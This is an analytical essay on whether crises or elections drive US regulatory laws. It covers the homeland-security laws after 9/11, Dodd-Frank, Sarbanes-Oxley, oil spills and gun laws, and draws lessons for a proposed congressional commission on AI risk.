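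Bush at first preferred a coordinator inside the White House. Lieberman introduced a bill for a full department on 11 October 2001, and Bush resisted the idea until June 2002, when he proposed a department of his own. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003) traces the bill's progress after that. The House passed it in July by 295 to 132. In the Senate, Democrats objected to the power Bush wanted to override civil service rules and union rights. Four attempts to end debate on Lieberman's version failed, as did one on a Republican alternative on 1 October.

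Bush then campaigned on the dispute, and on 5 November the Republicans won back the Senate. In Georgia, Saxby Chambliss defeated the Democratic senator Max Cleland after a television advertisement attacked Cleland's votes on homeland security. The Washington Times (2002), in a piece that reads as opinion, called Cleland's defeat the biggest reason the Democrats gave way. The Associated Press's *Senate Approves Homeland Security Department* (2002) reported that many Democrats reversed course after people partly blamed the homeland security fight for the party's losses. Two weeks after the election, the Senate passed a compromise that gave Bush most of the personnel powers he wanted.

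The outgoing Congress cast these votes, but the election still influenced Democrats because they knew they would have less power in January. The election mainly settled the terms of the department, since both parties already wanted one. A Democratic victory would probably have led to a department with stronger protections for its workers.

### Haste and fit

Some of the new rules closely matched the hijackers' methods. The hijackers had used knives, and the next day federal officials announced that passengers could no longer carry knives of any size, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ensuring Safety in the Skies*. The airport law required secure cockpit doors. It also required screening of all bags, a response to the older fear of bombs. Government Executive's *Panel highlights FAA failures before terrorist attacks* (2004) reports that the FAA had recognised the threat of suicide hijacking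 in March 1998 but later told airlines that it had no sign of any group planning one.

The new Department of Homeland Security was a worse fit. It absorbed about two dozen agencies and 170,000 employees, but left out the FBI and the CIA, which critics blamed most for missing the plot. It did include FEMA, which mainly dealt with floods and hurricanes. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that little about the attacks justified moving FEMA, because the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well. He thinks the new emphasis on terrorism weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, though he adds that FEMA was declining before the attacks and that Hurricane Katrina might have overwhelmed even a stronger agency. When Congress needed a design for the department, one was available from the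 Hart-Rudman Commission, which had made FEMA a key part of its proposed agency.

Congress examined the PATRIOT Act less than it would an ordinary bill. Senate leaders skipped the usual committee session for amending the text. Ashcroft testified to the Judiciary Committee for an hour and three-quarters, and senators had still not received answers to their written questions when they voted on the final bill. The House Judiciary Committee had substantially revised its own version, but House leaders replaced it with one close to the Senate's and the administration's, according to the ACLU. All three amendments offered by Russ Feingold, the only senator to vote against the bill, failed.

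Several of the powers applied beyond terrorism cases. Leahy, who supported the bill, told the Senate that it would change surveillance in all types of criminal investigation. The sunset clause did not cover secret searches, in which agents notify the owner only afterwards, or the new authority to record whom a criminal suspect contacts online.

Opinion on the results has not followed party lines. John Podesta, who had presented the Clinton administration's surveillance proposals in 2000 as White House chief of staff, wrote soon after the law passed that its electronic surveillance provisions were mostly sound despite the haste (*USA Patriot Act*). Dempsey (2003), a civil liberties advocate, told the Senate that critics objected to the weak standards for using the powers, not to the government's need for them. The Department of Justice called criticism of the expiring provisions misguided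 and asked Congress to make them all permanent. Dempsey's concern proved well founded for the business-records power. Georgetown Law recounts that leaks in 2013 revealed a secret interpretation of that power, which was found illegal, and that Congress then amended the law in 2015.

The main dispute over the airport law was about accountability. Representative James Oberstar called it the most important aviation security bill in 30 years. Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, told the 9/11 Commission that the law and an earlier airline rescue law had let airlines, airports and the FAA escape responsibility for their failures.

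### A commission that brought the subject back

By late 2002 Congress had passed three major laws without a full public account of how the attacks had succeeded. That November it created the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, usually called the 9/11 Commission. Its chair was Thomas Kean, a Republican, and its vice chair was Lee Hamilton, a Democrat who had also served on the Hart-Rudman Commission.

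When the 9/11 Commission asked for more time in early 2004, the White House and the Republican Speaker signalled their opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*. An extension would move any embarrassing findings closer to the presidential election. The commission got its extension and published in July, during the campaign, and its report became a bestseller. A Senate committee promptly drafted a bill based on the main recommendations, according to its own account, *9-11 Commission, Homeland Security, and Intelligence Reform*. The resulting law created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the intelligence agencies. Bush signed it on 17 December 2004, after winning re-election, so electoral pressure may have helped the bill, but turnover in office did not.

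Kean and Hamilton kept pressing for the rest. In December 2005 they said progress still fell far short, according to Domestic Preparedness, a trade journal. In January 2007, days after Democrats took control of the House, it passed a bill covering most of the remaining proposals, and a version became law that August. The change of control helped, but only with the proposals that remained. Walsh, Spring and colleagues (2007) argued in *How to Fix the 100 Hours Homeland Security Bill*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the 2004 law had already dealt with the most significant recommendations. Congress still largely ignored the advice to reform itself. Both commissions had asked it to concentrate oversight of homeland security in one committee per chamber, but more than 100 committees and subcommittees claimed a role in 2011–2013, according to a count cited by the Annenberg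 Public Policy Center.

The 9/11 Commission is now a model for some advocates of AI regulation. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposed in October that Congress set up a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, developers, public interest groups and independent experts. The commission would issue a first report within six months, covering the government's role, duties and penalties for companies that develop or deploy AI, how those companies should share information about risks, and the most urgent international agreements. Baird would require government safety reviews and place independent reviewers inside companies without waiting for the report. Baird aims to have proposals ready for the new Congress by spring 2027.

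The 9/11 Commission, which Baird presents as a way to build consensus quickly, reported almost three years after the attacks. The task force that the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002, when Baird led the foundation, is a better example of speed. By Baird's account, the task force took less than six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence, agencies began to adopt the plan, and the 9/11 Commission later took up its ideas.

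The 9/11 Commission could also rely on public anger about an attack that had already happened. Without a comparable AI disaster, the proposed commission would start closer to Hart-Rudman's position, although public concern about AI is already greater than concern about terrorism was in early 2001. Congress might ignore its report too, or use the inquiry to justify postponing a vote. The report could still give legislators a draft to adopt after a later incident, as Hart-Rudman's did for homeland security.

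## Was the financial regulation that followed 2008 the work of the crisis or of the election?

The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Barack Obama signed in July 2010, put new duties on banks, lenders and derivatives dealers. It followed a financial crisis and a change of government that came weeks apart. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and on 4 November voters elected Obama and enlarged the Democratic majorities in both chambers of Congress. The law probably needed both events, because Congress would have had little reason to act without the crisis and would have passed something much narrower without the election.

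Two other laws help to separate the effect of a crisis from that of an election, because Congress passed each after a financial shock with no election in between. They are the bank rescue of October 2008 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom.

| Law | Signed | Final House vote | Final Senate vote | Who held power |
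|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 30 July 2002 | 423–3 | 99–0 | Republican president and House, Democratic Senate |
| Bank rescue (Emergency Economic Stabilization Act) | 3 October 2008 | 263–171 | 74–25 | Republican president, Democratic Congress |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 21 July 2010 | 237–192 | 60–39 | Democratic president and Congress |

### The rescue of October 2008

After Lehman failed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage-backed securities and other assets that banks could no longer sell at a normal price. The House rejected the plan on 29 September by 228 votes to 205 (Congressional Record). Share prices fell by almost 9% that day.

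Two days later the Senate passed a reworked bill. It raised the limit on federal deposit insurance to $250,000, extended expiring tax breaks for business and energy, and stopped a tax increase due in 2009, as ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008) reported. The Washington Times (2008) described the additions as "sweeteners" to attract Republicans. On 3 October the House approved the bill and President George W. Bush signed it immediately.

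The rescue gained 58 votes in four days, though the House had the same members. Falling markets and the tax breaks both contributed, but the vote totals can't show how much each mattered. Loyalty to the president was not the reason, since House Republicans still opposed the bill by 108 to 91, while Democrats supported it by 172 to 63, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 681*.

A crisis can therefore reverse a vote in Congress within days, even when an election is a month away and the measure is unpopular. But the law Congress passed mostly provided money. It limited executive pay at firms that took help but left the rules on mortgages, derivatives and bank capital much as they were. By calming the panic, it may have made regulation less urgent. It also gave supporters of regulation a grievance to use later, the bailout itself. The official description of Dodd-Frank, as ProPublica gives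 it, lists among the law's aims "to protect the American taxpayer by ending bailouts".

### What Dodd-Frank required

Several of the new duties fell on the largest banks, with the threshold originally set at $50 billion in assets (Gould and Van Loo, 2025, *Legislating for the Future*). The Federal Reserve ran stress tests on these banks to estimate whether each would still have enough capital after a severe recession. The banks also had to file resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without bringing down other firms. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation both found a plan not credible, they could demand more capital, restrict the bank's growth and eventually order it to sell businesses.

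Dodd-Frank also changed the trade in swaps, which are derivatives in which two parties exchange payments tied to something such as an interest rate or a borrower's default. Before the crisis most swaps were private deals. The insurer AIG had sold so much protection against losses on mortgage securities that it could not pay, and the government had to rescue it. The new law required firms to put standardised swaps through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both. Companies that use swaps to hedge ordinary business risks, such as an airline's fuel costs, were exempt.

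The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over consumer rules from agencies whose main concern was keeping banks solvent. It could write rules for mortgages, credit cards and other loans, and penalise lenders that broke them. The Federal Reserve funded it, and this arrangement protected it from hostile majorities in the annual budget process.

A new council of regulators could also extend supervision to companies that were not banks. In the Senate debate on *Nonbank Financial Companies* (2010), John Kerry described the test as whether a company's financial distress could threaten the stability of the American financial system. Congress let regulators supervise firms it had not named in the statute. Legislators writing an AI law would need something similar, since the leading developers could change quickly.

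### Finding sixty votes

The House passed its version in December 2009, but the bill's sponsors in the Senate needed sixty votes to overcome a filibuster. When they first tried to open debate in April 2010, every Republican and the Democrat Ben Nelson voted against them, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *List of Financial Reform Vote by Senator* (2010). Republicans let debate begin later that week, and on 20 May the Senate passed its version by 59 votes to 39.

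Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, then presided over more than seven days of televised meetings to merge the two versions, as International Law Office (2010) recorded. The merged bill included a $19 billion fee on large banks and hedge funds, which negotiators dropped on 29 June to win Senate votes, according to ENR's *Senate Vote Is Next for Financial Regulation Bill*. They replaced it by closing the 2008 rescue programme to new commitments and raising banks' deposit insurance premiums. The House approved this text the next day with only three Republican votes. Senate Democrats still could not immediately find sixty votes and had to wait until after the 4 July holiday, FOW's *Senate passes Dodd-Frank reform* reported.

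On 15 July the Senate ended debate by 60 votes to 38 and then passed the bill. Fifty-five Democrats, two independents and three Republicans from Maine and Massachusetts supported it. The only Democrat to vote no, Russ Feingold, told the Senate that the reforms did not go far enough, according to Courthouse News.

Gould and Van Loo conclude that the law was possible only because of the large Democratic majorities elected in the wake of the crisis, and that one more defection would have killed it. This is true of the text that passed, but with fewer seats the sponsors could have kept trading provisions for votes, as they did with the bank fee.

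According to The New Republic's *A Wasted Crisis?*, the Washington Post reporter Robert Kaiser, who followed the bill from inside Congress, gave most of the credit to Frank and to Chris Dodd, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Kaiser thought the legislators next in line to chair their committees could easily have lost the bill.

### What would have passed without the election?

Democrats had controlled both chambers since January 2007, so the 2008 election changed party control only of the presidency. But the extra Senate seats mattered at least as much. Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats before the election and 58 at the final vote on Dodd-Frank, which three Republicans supported. In the earlier Senate, the same bill would have needed at least nine Republican votes, or ten if Feingold had still opposed it, and a Republican president's signature.

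The Bush administration had its own plan, the *Blueprint for a Modernized Financial Regulatory Structure*, which Paulson's Treasury published in March 2008. The Treasury had started it in 2007, partly because it feared that American markets were losing business to foreign ones. The blueprint proposed merging the regulator of savings banks into the regulator of national banks, and the futures regulator with the securities regulator. It also proposed a federal commission to set minimum standards for mortgage brokers. In the long run the Treasury wanted three main regulators: one for the stability of the whole market, one for the soundness of firms with government guarantees, and one for business conduct, including consumer protection. The plan was mainly to reorganise agencies, and it did not include compulsory stress tests, living wills or a general duty to clear derivatives.

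In July 2008, before Lehman failed, Bush and the Democratic Congress also created a stronger regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies. The same month, the Federal Reserve used a power it had held since 1994 to bar lenders from making high-priced mortgages without checking that borrowers could repay. As after Three Mile Island, a regulator with existing powers could act without a new majority in Congress. The Federal Reserve used existing powers again in early 2009 to run stress tests on the nineteen largest banks, more than a year before Dodd-Frank required such tests.

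Judging by this record, a divided government would probably have merged some agencies and given officials a way to wind up a large failing firm. It might also have agreed to some clearing of derivatives. It would have been much less likely to create an independent consumer bureau, because Republicans fought that harder than almost any other part of the bill.

The opposite case is an Obama victory without a financial crisis. The previous Democratic president, Bill Clinton, had signed the law that deregulated derivatives in 2000. Gould and Van Loo argue that Democratic leaders tend to avoid financial regulation because it divides progressives from moderates with ties to the industry. After the 2020 election, Democrats under Joe Biden passed major laws on climate, infrastructure and social policy but nothing comparable on finance. Their majorities were much smaller than Obama's, so the comparison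 is imperfect, but it suggests that a change of government alone would not have produced Dodd-Frank.

The crisis also influenced the election, so some of what looks like the election's contribution belongs to the crisis. Obama and his Republican opponent, John McCain, were close in the polls in early September 2008, and Obama pulled ahead after Lehman failed. He might well have won anyway, since Bush was unpopular and the economy was already in recession. But Democrats won one of their new Senate seats, in Minnesota, by 312 votes. Even a small effect of the crisis on voters could have decided that seat, and Dodd-Frank needed that senator's vote to pass.

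### Why Sarbanes-Oxley needed no new majority

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after revealing that it had misstated its earnings. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005) traces how Congress responded. In April 2002 the Republican House passed a fairly mild bill after one day of debate. Democrats controlled the Senate by one vote and wanted a stricter law. Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the Banking Committee, needed until the end of May to write a bill that all the committee's Democrats would accept, and another month to win over Michael Enzi, a Republican and the Senate's only certified public accountant. By then, the majority leader hoped at best for a vote after the August recess, and opponents thought that Enron had lost its force as an issue.

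WorldCom's accounting scandal broke on 26 June. Within three weeks the Senate had passed the bill with no votes against it. House Republicans then accepted nearly all of the Senate's text, and Bush signed it five weeks after the WorldCom news. This is good evidence that repeated events matter, because the second scandal led Congress to pass a bill that had stalled after the first.

Between January and July 2002, 77% of the business stories on the main network evening news programmes were about corporate scandals, up from 11% in the same months of 2001. By late July the S&P 500 share index had lost more than a third of its value in a year.

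The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee auditors, stopped them selling many consulting services to companies they audited, banned most company loans to executives and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Arthur Levitt, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under Clinton, had already tried to restrict auditors' consulting in 2000, but both parties in Congress had sided with the accountants. Levitt and his former chief accountant then advised the Democrats who drafted the act.

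Romano notes that no change of elected officials preceded the act, but the coming midterm elections worried members of both parties. Republicans feared that Democrats would portray them as soft on corporate crime. Party control also influenced the result. If Jim Jeffords had not left the Republican Party the year before, Republicans would have kept the Senate and probably passed a law closer to the House bill.

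Timing and blame explain why Sarbanes-Oxley passed almost unanimously and Dodd-Frank barely passed. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002, while the scandals were still in the news and markets were still falling. By the time Dodd-Frank passed in July 2010, almost two years had gone by since Lehman failed, and the panic was over. People also agreed more easily on the culprits in 2002, blaming executives who had lied and auditors who had let them. After 2008, many Democrats blamed Wall Street and weak regulation, while many Republicans blamed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and government housing policy, so the parties wanted different remedies.

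Industry was also weaker in 2002 than in 2010. The accounting profession had lost its credibility, and other companies disagreed about the Sarbanes-Oxley bill. The Business Roundtable, which represents large corporations, supported the Senate version, but the Chamber of Commerce, which has many small members, opposed it. Romano thinks large companies could bear the costs more easily and wanted to distance themselves from the scandals. The sponsors of Dodd-Frank were less successful at dividing the industry, although they avoided a fight with community banks and credit unions.

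Divided government may have helped the 2002 law pass, since neither party could leave the other to pass it and take the blame if it failed. In 2010 Republicans could oppose a popular-sounding bill and expect the majority to pass it anyway. An AI incident with an obvious culprit, a few months before an election, would be more like the WorldCom scandal. If the parties instead explained the incident in different ways, as they did the 2008 crisis, the size of the majority would matter much more.

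### Are crisis laws badly made?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks Congress legislates worst just after a crisis. In a 2005 article, she argues that the governance rules in Sarbanes-Oxley were recycled proposals with little connection to Enron's collapse, and that legislators hardly discussed them. The Senate added the ban on executive loans to the bill on the floor, without debate. Days earlier, Bush had told companies to stop making such loans, and the Banking Committee had preferred only to require disclosure. Romano also cites a campaign finance law that had been stuck in Congress until Enron failed, although nobody claimed that Enron's donations had caused its bankruptcy.

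She later turned this into a general "Iron Law" of financial regulation in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. In her account, crises drive Congress to pass major financial laws before it knows what went wrong, so it adopts ready-made solutions that often fit poorly. Even a sensible rule may soon be outdated because markets change, but American checks and balances make the law hard to revise.

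John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied that waiting for calm would usually mean getting no law. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) argues that financial firms normally win because they are fewer, richer and better organised than investors, who are numerous, scattered and individually have too little at stake to organise. A major crisis briefly changes this, because politicians can gain by organising on investors' behalf. When the crisis fades, the industry recovers its influence. Regulators then put the law into practice half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and Congress eventually cuts the law back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He admits that crisis laws contain flaws, but says the later part of the cycle usually removes them quickly.

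The timing of both laws supports Romano's complaint about haste. Even Dodd-Frank, which took almost two years, became law six months before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its report. The act also required companies to disclose their use of certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours, which had nothing to do with the crisis. And it left the future of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac unsettled, even though the government had taken both over in September 2008.

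Her charge of poor fit is less convincing for Dodd-Frank's main duties. Clearing was a response to AIG's failure, resolution plans to Lehman's, and the consumer bureau to reckless mortgage lending. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objects that the law combined hasty provisions with others drafted before the crisis. But provisions that specialists had debated for years may be safer than ones written in a hurry.

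Her evidence on Sarbanes-Oxley is also more mixed than her conclusion suggests. Romano lists sixteen studies of whether companies do better when their audit committees, which oversee the accounts, are independent of management. Most found no clear benefit, but five linked fully independent committees to less fraud, misreporting or aggressive accounting. Two of those five used only simple comparisons, and one counted only independent committees that also met at least twice a year. The companies had mostly chosen their own arrangements, so the studies are a weak guide to what happens when a law forces every company to comply. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepts that Sarbanes-Oxley was unevenly drafted but argues that it appears to have improved corporate governance. He also says there was not yet enough evidence to compare the costs of some provisions with their benefits.

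Coffee's argument fits the votes of 2002 well, since the accountants failed to stop a proposal they had defeated two years earlier. In 2010 the industry lost on the main bill but still won concessions at the height of public anger, including the removal of the $19 billion fee. Coffee's prediction of later erosion was also partly right, because Congress loosened Dodd-Frank for most large banks in 2018. This counts against Romano's view that crisis laws are hard to revise.

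The claim that scattered investors can win *only* in a crisis is harder to support. Conti-Brown and Feinstein, in *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), take a more hopeful view of Congress and describe much experimentation in financial law. Gould and Van Loo reply that the paper's cases include deregulation in 1999, pandemic spending in 2020 and laws from the 1930s, when Congress worked differently. None of these shows the present Congress imposing strict new duties on finance in calm times. Gould and Van Loo agree with Coffee about the larger danger, which they think is too little regulation of future risks, including those from AI.

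Romano's recent paper *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* compares important financial laws that followed crises with those that did not. The crisis laws led to much more regulation and tended to come from more liberal Congresses, with House majorities large and united enough to act without the other party. Major financial crises are rare, so the pattern rests on few cases, but it matches the contrast between October 2008 and July 2010. Officials already in office responded first, and the strictest rules came only with a larger majority that favoured regulation.

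The two sides of the dispute would write a crisis law differently. Romano wants an expiry date or a compulsory review a few years later, when legislators know more. Gould and Van Loo expect later Congresses to do too little, so they want broad powers for agencies, rules that tighten automatically as conditions change, and minimum standards that regulators can raise but not lower. For frontier AI, an expiry date would let Congress drop rules that technical progress had made pointless, but developers could also end the law on that date by blocking its renewal.

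## Why do many disasters lead to no new law?

Three Mile Island, September 11 and the collapse of Lehman Brothers all led to new rules, and they are well known partly for that reason. Anyone who learns about crises from such cases will overestimate how often crises lead to regulation. Choosing cases because they had the result one is trying to explain is called selection on the outcome.

Suppose a country has 100 serious disasters over fifty years and passes a major safety law after ten of them, plus two more in quiet times. Disasters then precede 83% of the laws, even though only 10% of disasters lead to one. The numbers are invented, but they show why a list of famous laws can't be used to estimate the odds that the next incident will lead to a law.

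Looking only at disasters that led to laws also distorts explanations of why those laws passed. If all ten laws existed in draft before the disaster, a ready draft looks decisive, but it would look much less so if 80 of the 90 disasters that led to no law also had a draft ready.

A fair sample would start with events chosen by features that could have been recorded at the time, such as deaths, damage or press coverage. The researcher would decide in advance how long to wait for a law and what kind of law counts, then follow every event, including the forgotten ones. The sample would also need periods without a disaster, because Congress sometimes regulates in calm times. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to cut pollution from power stations. It also repeats a 2007 complaint that almost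 everyone believes crises spur regulation, yet the belief is "virtually unexamined".

### Studies of many disasters

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is a large study that chose its cases without regard to the outcome. It covered 85 countries that had signed up to an international framework for reducing disaster risk. Governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. The study tested whether scores rose more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries where floods, storms and other hazards had been unusually frequent or severe, by the country's own long-term average, in the earlier period.

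Unusually high death tolls from disasters had a very weak and slightly negative relationship with changes in countries' scores. Chile and Japan, for example, both suffered far more deaths than their long-term averages, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's barely moved.

This is good evidence against the idea that more harm brings more reform. It is weaker evidence about regulating companies, because the scores measured preparation for natural hazards, which companies usually don't cause. Governments also had an obvious reason to grade themselves generously, and a law that resulted from one disaster might not show up in national averages.

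Birkland's comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents helps to explain why similar amounts of harm have different results. His lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005) sets out the model he used. In it, the attention a disaster receives depends on press coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the harm spreads, how many groups join the debate, and whether they praise or criticise existing policy. The model predicts only attention, and several more steps are needed to produce a law. According to a short profile of his research, *Thomas A. Birkland*, attention tended to rise with press coverage and damage, but the politics of each field made a substantial difference to what followed.

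Earthquakes and hurricanes are a useful comparison because both can kill many people and nobody causes either. Birkland lists more than a dozen laws and programmes that followed earthquakes, most of them in California. After the Long Beach earthquake of 1933 wrecked schools, the state required safer school buildings. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, it restricted building near faults and set new rules for hospitals. Even the Mexico City earthquake of 1985 led to Californian laws the following year. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but none for wind damage until 2004.

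He puts much of the difference down to experts. Seismologists and structural engineers formed a large professional community that kept pressing for action between earthquakes, while the community of hurricane experts was small. As a result, at congressional hearings that were not about a particular disaster, witnesses on earthquakes mainly discussed the national programme for reducing damage, while witnesses on hurricanes still mainly discussed relief money. The remedies also differed. Engineers can strengthen buildings against earthquakes, but protecting people from hurricanes often means telling them not to build on the coast, which is unpopular.

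Birkland's list has the selection problem too. It starts with laws and matches each to an earthquake, so it can't show how many earthquakes led to no law. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906, the deadliest in American history, is not on it. Local boosters denied the danger, and the main result Birkland mentions is the founding of a scientific society.

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of regulatory responses to crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures that hid inaction to stricter standards. The editors say they mostly studied crises after which some regulation changed, because they wanted to know how regulation changes rather than whether it does. They suggest American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible cases where regulation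 did not change.

Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists several factors that separate significant changes from cosmetic ones: reforms that the government had already worked on but could not pass, severe harm with clear villains and victims, a public that feels the same thing could happen to it, a persuasive account of events, and repeated crises. He adds that the process often takes a decade or more. A study that counted only laws passed within two years would therefore record some slow successes as failures.

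### Two oil spills

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 250,000 barrels of oil. President George H.W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990 (NOAA 2015). The drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels, almost twenty times as much as the Alaska spill, but Congress passed no comparable law.

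The 1990 act was demanding. According to Isacks's *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later*, it required tankers to have double hulls, made companies liable for spills even if they were not negligent, and set up a clean-up fund financed by a tax on oil.

Party control does not explain the different outcomes. Democrats held both chambers each time, and in 2010 they also had the presidency and two more Senate seats than in 1990. In *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, 2010), people who had worked on the 1990 act recalled that Congress had been trying for about a decade to write a single oil spill law but had been stuck on whether it should override state laws. The *Exxon Valdez* spill pushed Congress to settle the question, and the states kept their own rules. The main oil industry association supported the final text, which both chambers passed unanimously. Bush wanted an environmental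 record for his re-election campaign, so there was electoral pressure without turnover in office. But he threatened a veto unless the act limited companies' liability for damages, and Congress set the limit at $75 million.

In 2010 that limit became the main obstacle. The Senate Democrats' bill would have removed it. The industry association, Republicans and some Democrats from oil-producing states objected that only the largest companies could then afford to drill offshore. The House passed its own bill in July by 209 votes to 193. Senate leaders postponed a vote until September and never held it. Republicans won the House in November, which helped to close the policy window, and by January 2011 the law firm Winston & Strawn considered sweeping changes unlikely (*Oil Pollution Act*, 2011).

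Public attention had faded long before then. In *Reform in Real Time*, his chapter for *Policy Shock*, Carrigan counted articles on offshore oil and gas in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post*. There were 20 in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August coverage was approaching its usual level. Gallup's polls followed a similar pattern. In March 2010, more people prioritized energy production than the environment, by 7 percentage points. A month after the explosion, the environment led by 16 points. By March 2011, energy production led again, by 9.

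Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute told Mulkern that in 1990 members of both parties had felt pressure from voters to act, whereas by 2010 Republicans saw an advantage in opposing environmental groups. This is more convincing than his other explanation, that the Gulf spill produced fewer striking pictures than the one in Alaska, because Carrigan's figures suggest that people did notice the Gulf spill, at least in the first two months. Timing also mattered because Congress had more than a year and a half before the next election in 1989 but only six months in 2010.

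The Department of the Interior could act without Congress because it already regulated offshore drilling. In May 2010 it suspended new deep-water drilling. A court blocked the suspension, and the department replaced it with a similar one. In October it issued rules on well design, blowout preventers (the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency) and workplace safety. The workplace safety rule made an industry association's recommended practice mandatory. Officials had started preliminary work on that rule in 2006, but Carrigan thinks they made the practice mandatory only because of the spill.

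The department also split its offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. This was the most dramatic reform, but Carrigan finds that it barely changed how staff worked together. He argues that a symbolic response can hold off lasting changes until public opinion settles. The drilling rules were more than symbolic, because companies had to meet them before they could resume deepwater drilling.

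### Two school shootings

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported wider checks. On 17 April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the proposal, six votes short of the sixty it needed. Only four Republicans supported it.

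On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. The Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act by 65 to 33, with fifteen Republicans in favour, and the House passed it by 234 to 193. President Biden signed it 32 days after the shooting.

The death toll doesn't explain why Congress acted in 2022 but not in 2013, since more people died at Sandy Hook. The 2022 act was milder than the 2013 proposal. It tightened checks on buyers under 21, clarified which sellers need a dealer's licence, and funded mental health care, school security and state "red flag" programmes, which let courts temporarily remove guns from dangerous people. It did not extend checks to all private sales. The Senate might have passed this act in 2013, and the earlier proposal might well have failed again in 2022.

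Other circumstances had also changed. Ten days before Uvalde, a gunman had killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and the two attacks together may have had more influence than either alone. The National Rifle Association, the main gun lobby, opposed the 2022 act but was weaker after years of legal and financial trouble. Only two of the fifteen Republican senators who voted for the act were up for re-election that November. Democrats now held the House, which Republicans had controlled in 2013. That change helped, though no seats needed to change hands between the shooting and the vote.

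DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings often draw attention without changing policy. This is truer of Congress than of the states. New York passed stricter gun laws about a month after Sandy Hook, and Connecticut followed in April.

### A data breach and a pandemic

In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax revealed that hackers had taken personal data, including Social Security numbers, on what turned out to be about 147 million Americans. It was fairly clear that the breach happened because Equifax had failed to fix a software flaw that the government had warned about in March. The company's chief executive left within weeks.

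Congress still has not passed a general federal privacy law. In May 2018 it did require credit bureaus to let people freeze their credit files for free, in an act that also loosened the Dodd-Frank rules for most large banks. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal privacy regulator, generally could not fine a company for a first offence.

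A privacy bill came closest to becoming law in July 2022, when a House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The main disputes were whether it should override stronger state laws, especially California's, and whether individuals could sue companies. The Equifax breach did little to settle either question. The breach was also mainly a failure of data security, so a law about how companies collect and share data would have only partly addressed it.

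COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and a laboratory accident may have started the pandemic. Investigators never established whether one did, and American intelligence agencies still disagreed in 2025. The question also became partisan early. Safer laboratories would be worth having either way, but legislators who think the virus came from animals have less reason to treat the pandemic as a laboratory failure.

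After the Covid-19 pandemic began, the federal government addressed the risks of pathogen research mostly by setting conditions on federal money. In December 2022 Congress restricted funding for some pathogen research in countries of concern. The White House issued a stricter policy on risky research in 2024. In May 2025, just before that policy took effect, President Trump ordered a replacement and paused funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. Laboratories that took no federal money remained largely outside these rules. Five years after the pandemic began, Congress had passed no general law on laboratory safety.

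### Which conditions seem to matter?

| Event | Harm | What Congress did | Main action elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 250,000 barrels of oil | Passed the Oil Pollution Act in 17 months | States kept their own spill laws |
| *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010 | 11 deaths, 4.9 million barrels of oil | Passed no comparable law | New federal drilling rules within six months |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | 26 deaths at the school | Rejected wider background checks | New gun laws in some states |
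| Uvalde, 2022 | 21 deaths | Passed a modest gun law in 32 days | Little federal action before the law |
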